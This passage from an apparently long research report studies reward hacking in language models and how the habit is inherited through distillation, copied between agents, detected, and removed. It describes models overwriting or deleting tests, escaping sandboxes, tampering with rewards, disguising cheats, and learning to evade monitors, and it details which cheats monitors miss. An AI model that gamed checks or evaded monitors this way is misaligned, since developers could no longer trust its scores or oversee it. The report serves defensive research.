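and $h$ climbs from 10% to a little over 16%, where it stays. If the effect is twice as strong, with both factors of 0.5 in front of $h$ replaced by 1, there is no level at which it settles. The share goes from 10% to 18%, 26%, 35% and 46%. If only the writing gets worse and an independent checker goes on missing half the loopholes, even the stronger effect levels off at 20%.

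Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) indicates how common faulty tasks can be in a real pipeline. In April 2026, the company froze changes to its production RL environments, the tasks and scoring systems in which its models train, for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated the flagged ones only after fixing them.

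The 10% counts environments, including some whose tasks were merely broken, so it doesn't measure how often models cheated or how much training took place in each environment. It could also be too low, since Anthropic says that its detection misses some flawed environments and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI also named its RL environments as a source of its models' misbehaviour that summer.

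Anthropic says the backlog arose because it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and because a person had to decide what to do about each warning. It does not say that models wrote the faulty environments, or that the faults became more common from one model to the next. Overworked people alone could produce the same 10%, so the figure is consistent with Brown's conjecture but is not evidence for it.

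Experimental evidence supports half of the loop, that training on gameable tasks can make a model behave much worse. Anthropic deliberately trained one of its larger models on 80 real environments that models had gamed in training or that reviewers had found to be gameable. The model developed a strong drive to score well. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, it did nothing as serious in the cybersecurity simulations, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. However, the training concentrated gameable tasks, whereas a production model would encounter them mixed in with a great many sound ones.

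The other half of the loop, in which a cheating model writes or approves worse tasks, is still a guess. The opposite could even happen, since a model that knows many exploits might be good at finding loopholes if a developer asked it to look, although the models EleutherAI trained on exploits still missed about two thirds of the new types. Honest models can also make bad checks, as happened with many of the repair tests in the coding audit. To test the conjecture fairly, researchers could have an honest model and a cheating one write tasks to the same instructions, then count the loopholes in each set.

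Some evidence also suggests that the distortion may not grow. Anthropic reports evidence that training environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking, which would lower $A$. Gray Swan also measured low cheating rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, which are hard to reconcile with runaway growth at those companies. But in a later account of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that monitoring and reducing reward hacking in RL get harder as models advance. If $r$ in the first model fell from 90% to 80% for that reason, $k$ would rise from 0.625 to 1.25, and contamination that had been fading would start to grow.

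### Shortcuts that agents copy from one another

Cheating can also spread without training. Companies increasingly have teams of AI agents build on each other's work, and an agent that finds another agent's shortcut in a shared file may use it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly running the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct solution could pass every test. The instructions forbade special-casing the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway.

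Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Among agents who could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who could see only honest work.

Some of that gap may come from the problems themselves. The cheats in these teams arose naturally, so agents who saw only honest work may more often have had problems that were hard to game. Vaid removed this difficulty in another experiment by controlling how many accepted cheats appeared in the record. With gpt-5.6-luna, 44% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% did when it contained one. The same change raised gpt-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. The effect is smaller than the gap between 94% and 4% suggests, but still very large.

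The 44% is surprisingly high for agents that had seen no cheating. Vaid traced much of it to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that were not given the sentence.

An accepted cheat seems to give an agent both permission to cheat and a working method. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning, and when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because in one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass a test that every honest solution fails.

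Pressure can also push an agent towards a shortcut. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which only one kind of pressure raised cheating. The agent was told that it had already failed several times and that its team lead had criticised the attempts. A pipeline that retries hard tasks and shows each agent the previous failures might create that pressure by accident.

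Copying also reached agents that had never seen the original cheat. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' code without a label showing whether the check had accepted it. Each network included planted honest agents and one planted agent that cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. In smaller teams, warnings were much less effective when a cheat was labelled as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

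Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not reflect a lasting difference between companies, because Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

M1's accepted shortcuts may still be in the company's code when M2 starts work there, so M2 could pick them up even if it learned none in training. Vaid's results suggest that the habit would fade once the examples were out of sight, but examples in a code repository stay in sight for years. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, and in the large networks none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the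 second problem.

Training could make such a temporary habit permanent. Suppose M1's agents solve 600 tasks honestly and attempt 50 more whose tests are faulty. At the 7% rate for agents working alone, they would produce three or four passing cheats, or 0.6% of the passing transcripts. At the 94% rate for agents who can see an accepted cheat, they would produce 47, or 7.3%. M2 would learn from about 13 times as many cheats in the second case, even though M1's weights would be the same in both. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats do lasting harm once they enter a training set. For M2, the answer would depend on $A$, which nobody has measured in production.

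## How inherited gaming is detected

A company that suspects M2 learned to overwrite tests from M1 has to show first that M2 cheats, and then that it learned to cheat from M1. Hidden checks, monitors and probes can help show that M2 cheats. Tracing the cheating to M1 is harder, and the best evidence usually comes from retraining a model.

### Checks the model can't reach

The most direct way to detect inherited gaming is to score the same work twice, once with the proxy reward and once with a check that the model can neither see nor change. A locked copy of the tests would have exposed all 50 of M1's cheats. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) based the reward in its RL runs on an evaluator with a loophole and used a strict evaluator only for auditing.

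Models with similar scores on visible tests can differ greatly on hidden ones. In *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long tasks, both weak and strong models got nearly full marks on the visible tests, and the weaker ones fell behind only on the hidden tests. But Khalifa and colleagues point out that a model can also fail hidden tests through an honest mistake. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, notes that SpecBench counts the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, while reporting that deliberate exploits are rare.

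Comparing visible and hidden test scores also misses cheating that doesn't work. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected a large set of coding attempts, many of which took shortcuts. Only 13% of the shortcuts in its test set passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones when the model could edit the tests, compared with 80% when the tests were read-only. Most of the rest failed the visible tests too. A company that keeps only passing transcripts would not train M2 on those failures, but they are still evidence about M1's habits.

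The hidden answers also have to be right. If M1 wrote the hidden tests, they may have the same faults as the visible ones. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that doesn't need a second set of answers, for one kind of logic puzzle. The model is given some trains going east and others going west, and must find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A simple checker tests only whether the answer sorts these trains correctly, so a plain list of the eastbound trains passes. Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. The list then fails because it depends on the old names, while a real rule still works.

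This method needs only a model's output, so outsiders can use it on closed models. GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The method works only where someone can change a task's surface features without changing its solution.

A company can also examine the checker before any model trains on it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this by fuzzing, or feeding a program many unusual inputs to see where it fails. Fuzzing can reveal, for example, that a checker accepts whatever a program prints as evidence that the program works. It requires no transcripts, but it can show only that M1 could have cheated.

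### Monitors that read transcripts

A monitor is usually a language model that reads the record of what another model did and flags anything suspicious. It doesn't need hidden answers, and it can catch failed attempts at gaming.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test of the company's monitoring during RL. Anthropic ran a key component of this monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks, and it detected about 90% of them. A hack counted as detected if the monitor flagged it often enough that Anthropic would have rated it a severe issue if it had appeared in training. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many individual gamed transcripts the monitor would flag.

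The monitor did not reliably catch a model that did only the graded part of a task, looked for tasks offering free points, or stated wrong answers confidently enough to satisfy a grader model. It also misclassified an attempt to misuse a tool as inefficiency, and did not flag one hack because the model's instructions described the hack as permissible. None of these involves an obvious act like deleting a test. Recall also falls when a model deliberately disguises its cheating.

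A monitor can't count on a model to admit to gaming. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 runs that two judge models had both labelled as reward hacking. In 59% of them, the agent's writing identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In 43% of the runs, it identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy.

Monitors also have to distinguish cheating from honest failure, which is much more common. Kezendirane had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, match orders to delivery records. Its score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete, so it could cheat by removing difficult orders or by marking unfinished ones complete. It tried one of these tricks in 14 of 60 runs and failed honestly in 35.

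| Monitor | Cheating attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for the two tricks | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for anything that inflates the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to look for anything that inflates the score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules, with no language model | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

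Changing the small monitor's instructions mostly traded missed cheats for false alarms. The fixed rules did best, but they cover only tricks someone has already thought of. Kezendirane then wrote runs with a new trick, in which the agent added orders to its list and completed them to raise its score. Gemini usually described the trick correctly but did not call it cheating in any of the first 5 runs or the 25 that followed. The small Llama monitor, reading the full record, flagged all 25 of the later runs and none of 25 similar honest ones, but its explanations described things that had not happened.

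A fixed rule may detect inherited gaming better than these results suggest. If M1 gamed its tests by writing to the test file and M2 copied that trick exactly, a rule that detects such writes will catch it. But the rule would miss an M2 that had learned a more general tendency to cheat and cheated in other ways, as some of the student models in Khalifa and colleagues' study did.

A monitor's recall can also depend on which model it is monitoring. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers set monitors to flag 2% of honest passing runs. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 read transcripts with the reasoning hidden and caught 86% of one model's hacks, but only 61% of hacks by models with extra character training. The paper attributes most of the gap to differences in which tasks the models hacked.

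Finding the exact step at which a model cheated is harder still. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) inserted cheating commands into 169 transcripts and asked monitors to identify them. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of those commands, but it was right about only 55% of the commands it flagged. The best monitor overall, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines these two rates.

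### Probes that read internal states

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which can carry information that never appears in its output. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract one kind of information from them. HackTrace (Jiang et al., October 2026) uses probes to detect cheating in code.

Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming-contest problems, with up to three turns per attempt. Their prompts permitted shortcuts. With a neutral prompt and read-only tests, the model took shortcuts only 0.9% of the time. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts and a simple rule labelled the rest. Cheating counted even if it failed. This mattered because probes trained only on successful cheats often ranked failed cheats as less suspicious than honest work.

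The main probe reads activations from two of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. It scores every token the model writes and averages the eight highest scores, so a few suspicious lines can stand out in a long program. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds little computation and can flag the program before the model finishes writing it.

Jiang and colleagues measure accuracy with AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against false alarms. It equals the chance that a detector gives a random gamed attempt a higher score than a random honest one, with ties counting half:

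$$\text{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the gamed and the honest attempt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two gamed attempts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the gamed attempt wins three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75.

Models cheat more on some problems than on others, so a detector could do well just by recognising those problems. To rule this out, Jiang and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each problem and averaged the results. This within-problem AUC was 0.987 for the main probe, and 0.997 when they combined several probes with simple features of the finished files. The probe was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of cheating. When its training examples included no test tampering, its AUC on test tampering was 0.76.

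The researchers also applied their existing probes to Qwen3-8B's activations as it processed solutions that Qwen3.5-4B had written to short Python problems. One probe reached a within-problem AUC of 0.917. The main probe, which had done better in the original environment, reached only 0.634, so a developer could easily have picked the wrong one. The gamed and honest solutions also came from differently trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, so the probe's score may partly reflect which copy wrote each solution. If the better result holds up elsewhere, a company could use a newer model to search M1's old transcripts even after deleting M1.

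### Why most flags can be wrong

AUC doesn't depend on how common cheating is, but the usefulness of a flag does. If a share $p$ of transcripts are gamed, and a detector has recall $r$ and flags a fraction $f$ of honest transcripts, then the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

If 1% of 10,000 transcripts are gamed, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate would flag 90 of the 100 gamed transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, would be correct.

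| Gamed transcripts | False alarm rate | Flags that are real, at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 8.3%, as in M1's kept transcripts | 5% | 62% |

When gaming is rare, cutting false alarms increases the share of flags that are real far more than raising recall does. Even perfect recall would raise that share only from 15% to 17%. Adding a second detector also helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it were equally accurate, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77% of the remaining flags would be real.

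The combined version of HackTrace caught 99% of shortcuts at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 92% at a rate of 0.1%. If 1% of transcripts were gamed, half of its flags would be correct at the 1% false alarm rate, and about 90% at the 0.1% rate. The detection and false alarm rates come from HackTrace's own test environment and may not hold elsewhere.

A company can estimate how much gaming there is without knowing which flags are real. If a fraction $F$ of all transcripts are flagged, then

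$$p = \frac{F-f}{r-f}$$

In the example, $F$ is 5.85%, which gives the correct estimate of 1%. But when gaming is rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can distort the estimate. If the true false alarm rate were 5.5% and the company believed it was 5%, it would estimate that 0.6% of the transcripts were gamed even if none were.

### Finding out where the habit came from

The company can test whether M2 learned to cheat from M1 by training a control student in the same way as M2, but on data from a teacher that doesn't cheat. If the control student cheats less, the difference is an estimate of what M2 inherited. Mansurov and colleagues used such a control in their GPQA experiments to separate the effect of leaked exam questions from the effect of distillation itself. By similar reasoning, monitors in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) are expected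 to flag only the hacks beyond those a control model would commit anyway.

Control students can show that an obvious explanation is wrong. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied how a backdoor passes from teacher to student. Their teachers refused requests that ended with the letters "tq". They distilled each teacher into a smaller student using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the letters. They then trained control students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers, with the standard refusal wherever "tq" appeared.

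The researchers measured how much more often a student refused after "tq" than after other odd pairs of letters. The difference was 91 percentage points with a teacher and 89 without one for Llama, and 81 and 77 for Gemma, so these students could learn the backdoor from the 150 examples alone. Only the smallest student, from the Qwen family, needed its teacher. Its difference was 51 points with the teacher and 1 point without.

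Results also varied between students of the same teacher, in one case more than between teachers. A company should therefore train several students of each kind, because a difference between just two students could be due to chance.

Training many students takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to trace a behaviour to particular training examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested such methods on datasets with a few planted bad examples, since in ordinary data nobody knows the true cause. Tracing is harder in RL. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used extra reward to strengthen a model's habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then tried to find the attempts that had earned this reward.

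The standard methods compare gradients, which describe how each attempt pushes the model's weights. These methods mostly identified the steps at which the model had learned anything at all, and so did a ranking by gradient size that ignored the habit. As a result, both seemed to find the right attempts more than four times as often as chance. Results for individual attempts changed from run to run.

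Nautiyal got clearer evidence by retraining the model without the rewarded attempts in an earlier, very similar set-up. The habit became 15 to 35 percentage points less common across three runs, while removing the same number of random attempts made no difference.

### An invented audit

Suppose M2 overwrites tests in 8% of difficult coding tasks, and the company wants to know why. M2's SFT data contains 20,000 examples, including M1's 600 transcripts. The company trains three groups of three students, all with the same RL, and tests each student on 1,000 tasks.

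| Source of the 600 transcripts | Tasks in which students overwrote tests |
|---|---|
| M1, including its 50 cheats | 7%, 8% and 9% |
| A teacher that never cheated | 2%, 3% and 4% |
| M1, with honest solutions in place of the cheats | 2%, 4% and 4% |

M1's transcripts account for about five of the eight points, and the other three have another cause. Replacing the 50 transcripts in which M1 cheated removes nearly all of the five-point effect, so there is no clear sign that M1's honest transcripts also passed on the habit.

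The company next checks whether its RL rewards favour overwriting. It finds 400 training tasks on which M2 overwrote the tests in one attempt and left them alone in another. It then scores both attempts under every reward signal. For a signal $R_k$, the average advantage of overwriting is

$$U_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[R_k(y_i^{+}) - R_k(y_i^{-})\right]$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the attempt that overwrote the tests and $y_i^{-}$ the one that didn't. Comparing attempts at the same task prevents differences in difficulty from distorting the result.

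| Reward signal | Overwriting scored higher | Leaving tests alone scored higher | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 240 | 8 | 152 |
| M1 as judge | 236 | 164 | 0 |
| Correct formatting | 61 | 58 | 281 |

The first signal gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so $U_k$ is (240 − 8)/400, or 0.58. RL would therefore strengthen overwriting even in a model that had inherited only a little of it. The judge also favours overwriting, by more than chance would explain. Formatting makes no difference to this, but the judge may be responding to the claim "all tests pass", which those attempts usually include. The company can check by deleting that claim and having M1 judge the attempts again.

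Finally, the company searches M2's SFT data for commands that write to a test file. It finds 500 examples, and people read them all. In 430, the user had asked for changes to the tests. The other 70 are cheats, the 50 from M1 and 20 from an even older model that nobody had suspected. Those 20 were in every student's training data, which may explain part of the remaining three points.

OpenAI traced its goblins with the same kinds of reward comparison and data search. Neither method requires retraining, so a company would probably do both before training any control students. A real model's lineage, the record of which models and data went into it, can also span more than two generations. Anthropic says that early in training Mythos Preview, it used transcripts from models that were themselves trained on transcripts from still earlier models.

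### When the old transcripts are gone

A company may delete M1's raw transcripts or keep too little of them to be useful. Nautiyal's training logs stored only hashes, short codes that can identify a text but not reproduce it, so the study had to generate new attempts from a saved model.

| Method | What it needs | Without M1's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden checks | Reliable checks that the model can't reach | Work on new runs of M2, and of M1 if the company kept it |
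| Transcript monitors | A record of what the model did | Work only on new runs |
| Probes | Activations, or text for another model to read | Work only on new runs |
| Control students | Suspect data, clean data and training runs | Need M1 to write new data, unless M2's training set survives |
| Reward comparison | Matching outputs and the original reward signals | Works with M2's outputs |
| Data search | M2's training data and a feature to search for | Works if M2's training set survives |

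Running M1 again is a good substitute only if the conditions are the same. If the company has since locked its test files, M1 can't overwrite them, and its new transcripts will look cleaner than the ones M2 learned from. The company would have to restore the old environment, including its loopholes, in a secure sandbox.

A company that doesn't know which model taught M2 may be able to find out. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares candidate teachers by testing whose answers most resemble the student's training data. The method identified the true teacher in controlled experiments, even when the test prompts were very different from the original ones. This can show that M2 learned from M1, but not that it learned to cheat from M1. A saved training curve may also show the slowdown that Tiapkin and colleagues associated with teacher hacking, but that wouldn't reveal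 overwritten tests either.

If M1, its transcripts and M2's training set are all gone, the company can still show that M2 cheats and that its rewards encourage cheating, but it can no longer measure how much of that cheating M2 inherited from M1.

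## Cleaning the data and resetting the baseline

Once the company knows that M2 cheats and that M1's score was inflated, it has to change M2's training and, separately, rescore M1.

### Remedies tried on the Countdown puzzles

The obvious way to repair M2's training is to delete M1's 50 cheats and train again. Finding them requires a better check than the one they already passed, and filtering may still miss a habit hidden in text that looks clean. Khalifa and colleagues compared filtering with three remedies that act during RL. They tested all four on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had gamed over 96% of the puzzles after SFT on o4-mini's solutions followed by RL.

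One remedy was a warning in the prompt. A mild version told the model to leave test.py alone, and a strict version also forbade every other way of cheating and said that trying one would invalidate the solution. Another remedy was a reward penalty, under which a successful cheat earned $1-p$ instead of 1, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The third was inoculation prompting, in which the model is told during training that it may cheat, and the instruction is dropped afterwards. This is meant to teach the model to cheat only when permitted, rather than as a general habit.

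| Remedy | Cheating | Puzzles solved honestly | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing cheats before SFT | Near zero | About 78%, the highest | A reliable check of every example, once |
| Reward penalty | Under 20% | Recovered and kept rising | A cheat detector running throughout RL |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost none without the instruction | Fell early, then partly recovered | Knowledge of the shortcut |
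| Mild warning | Under 20% | About 40% | A sentence in the prompt |
| Strict warning | Under 20% | Fell to zero | A few sentences in the prompt |

The warnings stopped the cheating faster than the penalties did, so a developer who tracked only the cheating rate might have chosen the strict warning and ended up with a model that solved nothing.

The penalties reduced cheating even though they left some incentive to cheat. At the largest penalty, a cheat still earned a reward of 0.25, while an honest failure earned nothing. The benefit also carried over to ordinary programming, where the share of passing solutions that were cheats fell as the penalty increased, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on the LeetCode problems.

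But these penalties relied on a perfect detector. A model can game a Countdown puzzle only by changing something it should have left alone, so comparing the files before and after catches every cheat. That comparison is less reliable in real coding work, because users often ask for changes to the tests.

### What inoculation leaves behind

During inoculated training, the models cheated on nearly every puzzle, as the instruction allowed. If the company removed the instruction from those transcripts and used them as worked examples for M3, it would be showing M3 a model that cheats on ordinary requests.

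Inoculation prompts can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic uses them as a backup, in case bad behaviour in training spreads more widely, but its RL monitoring missed one hack because of permission given in an inoculation prompt.

A variant, described in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, has the model make its attempts under one prompt, then trains it on those attempts under a more permissive one. Training therefore never rewards the model for misbehaving after being asked to behave well. Telling the model in advance that cheating is acceptable seems a poor substitute. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and found that this did not prevent the wider misconduct that can follow from learning to cheat.

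Inoculation can also leave the bad behaviour in place but harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful material such as insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Inoculation prompts removed this misbehaviour in standard tests, but it came back when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the two had opposite meanings. It was weaker but still present when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. None of these experiments involved gaming a test, but a company that relies on inoculation should test M2 with prompts that resemble the ones from training.

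### When a penalty hides the cheating

A penalty can discourage only the cheats that a monitor recognises. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Countdown puzzles with Qwen3-8B. The monitor caught every case in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes. It missed two other cheats, in which the model deleted the rule that each number must be used once or swapped the puzzle for an easier one.

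When penalized for flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the test and learned to delete the rule instead, which it did in about 26% of attempts. The monitor no longer detected the problem, and the size of the penalty made little difference.

More accurate monitors don't necessarily solve this. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that models often learned to evade monitors that had been highly accurate before training. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes worked as well or better, even when less accurate, because a model can't learn to exploit errors that have no pattern. Adding easier problems to training also reduced cheating, presumably because honest work then earned reward more often.

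After early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed reckless behaviour, such as destroying things to get past an obstacle, Anthropic also added training environments designed to elicit this behaviour and penalise it. These environments give no reward for finishing the task, so misbehaviour that goes undetected isn't rewarded.

### Confining the cheats to parts that can be deleted

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, uses the monitor without letting it affect the reward. The model can still learn to cheat, but GRAFT is designed to keep what the model learns about cheating in a part of the network that can be removed later.

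1. The researchers freeze the original model and add two small groups of new neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. The model attempts tasks with both adapters on. The monitor flags the cheats it recognises, but the model receives the same reward either way.
3. An unflagged attempt updates both adapters. A flagged attempt updates only the forget adapter, at double strength.
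4. Alongside this, the model practises with only the retain adapter on, using separate tasks that it can't game. These are called anchor tasks.
5. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

In symbols, let $\ell$ be the training loss on one attempt, $N$ the number of attempts, and $\nabla_R$ and $\nabla_F$ the gradients for the retain and forget adapters. The two updates follow

$$g_R = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla_R\,\ell + \sum_{\text{anchor}} \nabla_R\,\ell\Big], \qquad g_F = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla_F\,\ell + 2\sum_{\text{flagged}} \nabla_F\,\ell\Big]$$

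The factor of 2 makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without this factor, training would strengthen flagged cheats less than unflagged ones, which would work like a mild penalty and push the model toward avoiding the monitor.

On the Countdown puzzles, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After the researchers deleted one adapter, it cheated in 1.6% of attempts, counting every kind of cheat, compared with 4.7% before RL. In a version of the task that it couldn't game, it also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had at the start. When the researchers instead let every attempt update both adapters and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so deleting an adapter is not enough by itself.

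This result is weaker evidence about undetected cheats than it seems. The model hardly tried them, because it was already earning full reward by replacing the test. Ward and colleagues also used six toy tasks, and in some of them a much smaller model used undetected tricks throughout training. In one task, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is and earned a bonus for padding words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor missed "indeed". A penalty produced a model that always wrote "indeed", while GRAFT mostly removed the padding, including "indeed".

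GRAFT didn't always work. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable words in an arithmetic task, the model trained with GRAFT still cheated about 60% of the time. GRAFT can remove an undetected cheat only if the cheat has enough in common with the detected ones.

Another experiment comes closer to the company's situation, because the student model learned from other models' transcripts. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding transcripts from leading models. Half of the transcripts were cheats, and only a fifth of those cheats were labeled. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, models trained with most methods cheated less than about 5% of the time, and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

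The labelled cheats were a random sample, though, while a real monitor tends to miss whole kinds of cheat. The researchers also trained only one model with each method. Their RL experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, single-response tasks, and monitors with simple rules. They chose settings in which penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice.

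Models trained with GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than models trained with a penalty, perhaps because some useful skills ended up in the deleted adapter. If a model cheats on every attempt, the retain adapter has no honest attempts to learn from. When only half of the Countdown prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting, which is much simpler, did as well as GRAFT.

### A different teacher, or more data

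The company could also replace M1 with a teacher built on an unrelated base model. This should reduce hidden transfer, which seems to need closely related models. It would not prevent ordinary copying, since Qwen models picked up o4-mini's cheats without being closely related to it. The company would have to collect and check all the transcripts again, possibly from a teacher that is worse at its tasks. It would also have to give up logit distillation if it couldn't access the new teacher's probabilities. These drawbacks would be hard to justify if hidden transfer turns out to be weak in normal training.

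Adding independently made examples dilutes the cheats, but cutting their share from 8.3% of M1's 600 transcripts to 1% of the enlarged set would take 4,400 clean solutions. If people wrote them at \$10 each, which is probably too low a price for a worked solution, they would cost \$44,000. That might still not be enough, since a share of about 1% made two of Khalifa and colleagues' models cheat almost constantly. Reading the 600 transcripts and deleting the 50 cheats would cost much less.

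Diluting bad training data can also make its effects harder to notice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave almost no harmful answers in the standard test, but 22.3% of its answers were harmful when the researchers asked it to format them as Python code, which resembled the bad examples. Even after further training on 10,000 good examples, models could still misbehave when given cues from the bad data.

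### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

If the company notices gaming early enough, it can undo the training. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of RL on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of gaming. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had these habits, changed the environments where it had learned them, and resumed training.

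This set training back three days and took extra work to fix the environments. It also required a saved checkpoint and a fairly good idea of when the trouble had started. It didn't remove every kind of gaming. In April, Anthropic said it had "mitigated but not eliminated" the direct effects of reward hacking on the model.

Rolling back a model takes much longer once another model has learned from its outputs. Suppose M2 and M3 each take 60 days to train. If the company notices M2's cheating three days after it starts, it loses three days. If it notices after M3 has finished, it has to retrain M2, collect new transcripts from it, and train M3 again, which takes at least 120 days. Restoring an old checkpoint of M2 would not remove the transcripts already in M3's training set. The company would also need good records of where its data came from to find every dataset, set of labels and answer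 key that M2 had contributed to.

A different fault at Anthropic affected three models before anyone reported it. A technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes, and the same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. No model taught another to cheat in this case, but undoing the error completely would have meant retraining all three.

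### Rescoring M1

None of these repairs changes M1's published 60%. To correct it, the company has to close the loophole in the test and rerun both models under the same conditions, as Anthropic did for an older model after its context-length bug.

The same approach works when a company creates a new test. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic built an evaluation of biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would give it a reason to stop. The company kept it out of training and ran it on older and newer Claude models. The behaviour generally became less common over time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates. Because every model took the same test, the comparison did not depend on old scores.

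Old models aren't always available, and rerunning them takes time. Until the company can rerun M1, it can publish M1's score under several ways of counting cheated attempts, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. M1 attempted 1,000 tasks, solved 550 and cheated on 50, while M2 solved 580 honestly.

| Step | M1 | M2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count M1's cheats as successes (the published score) | 60.0% | 58.0% | −2.0 |
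| Discard M1's cheating attempts | 57.9% | 58.0% | +0.1 |
| Count M1's cheats as failures | 55.0% | 58.0% | +3.0 |
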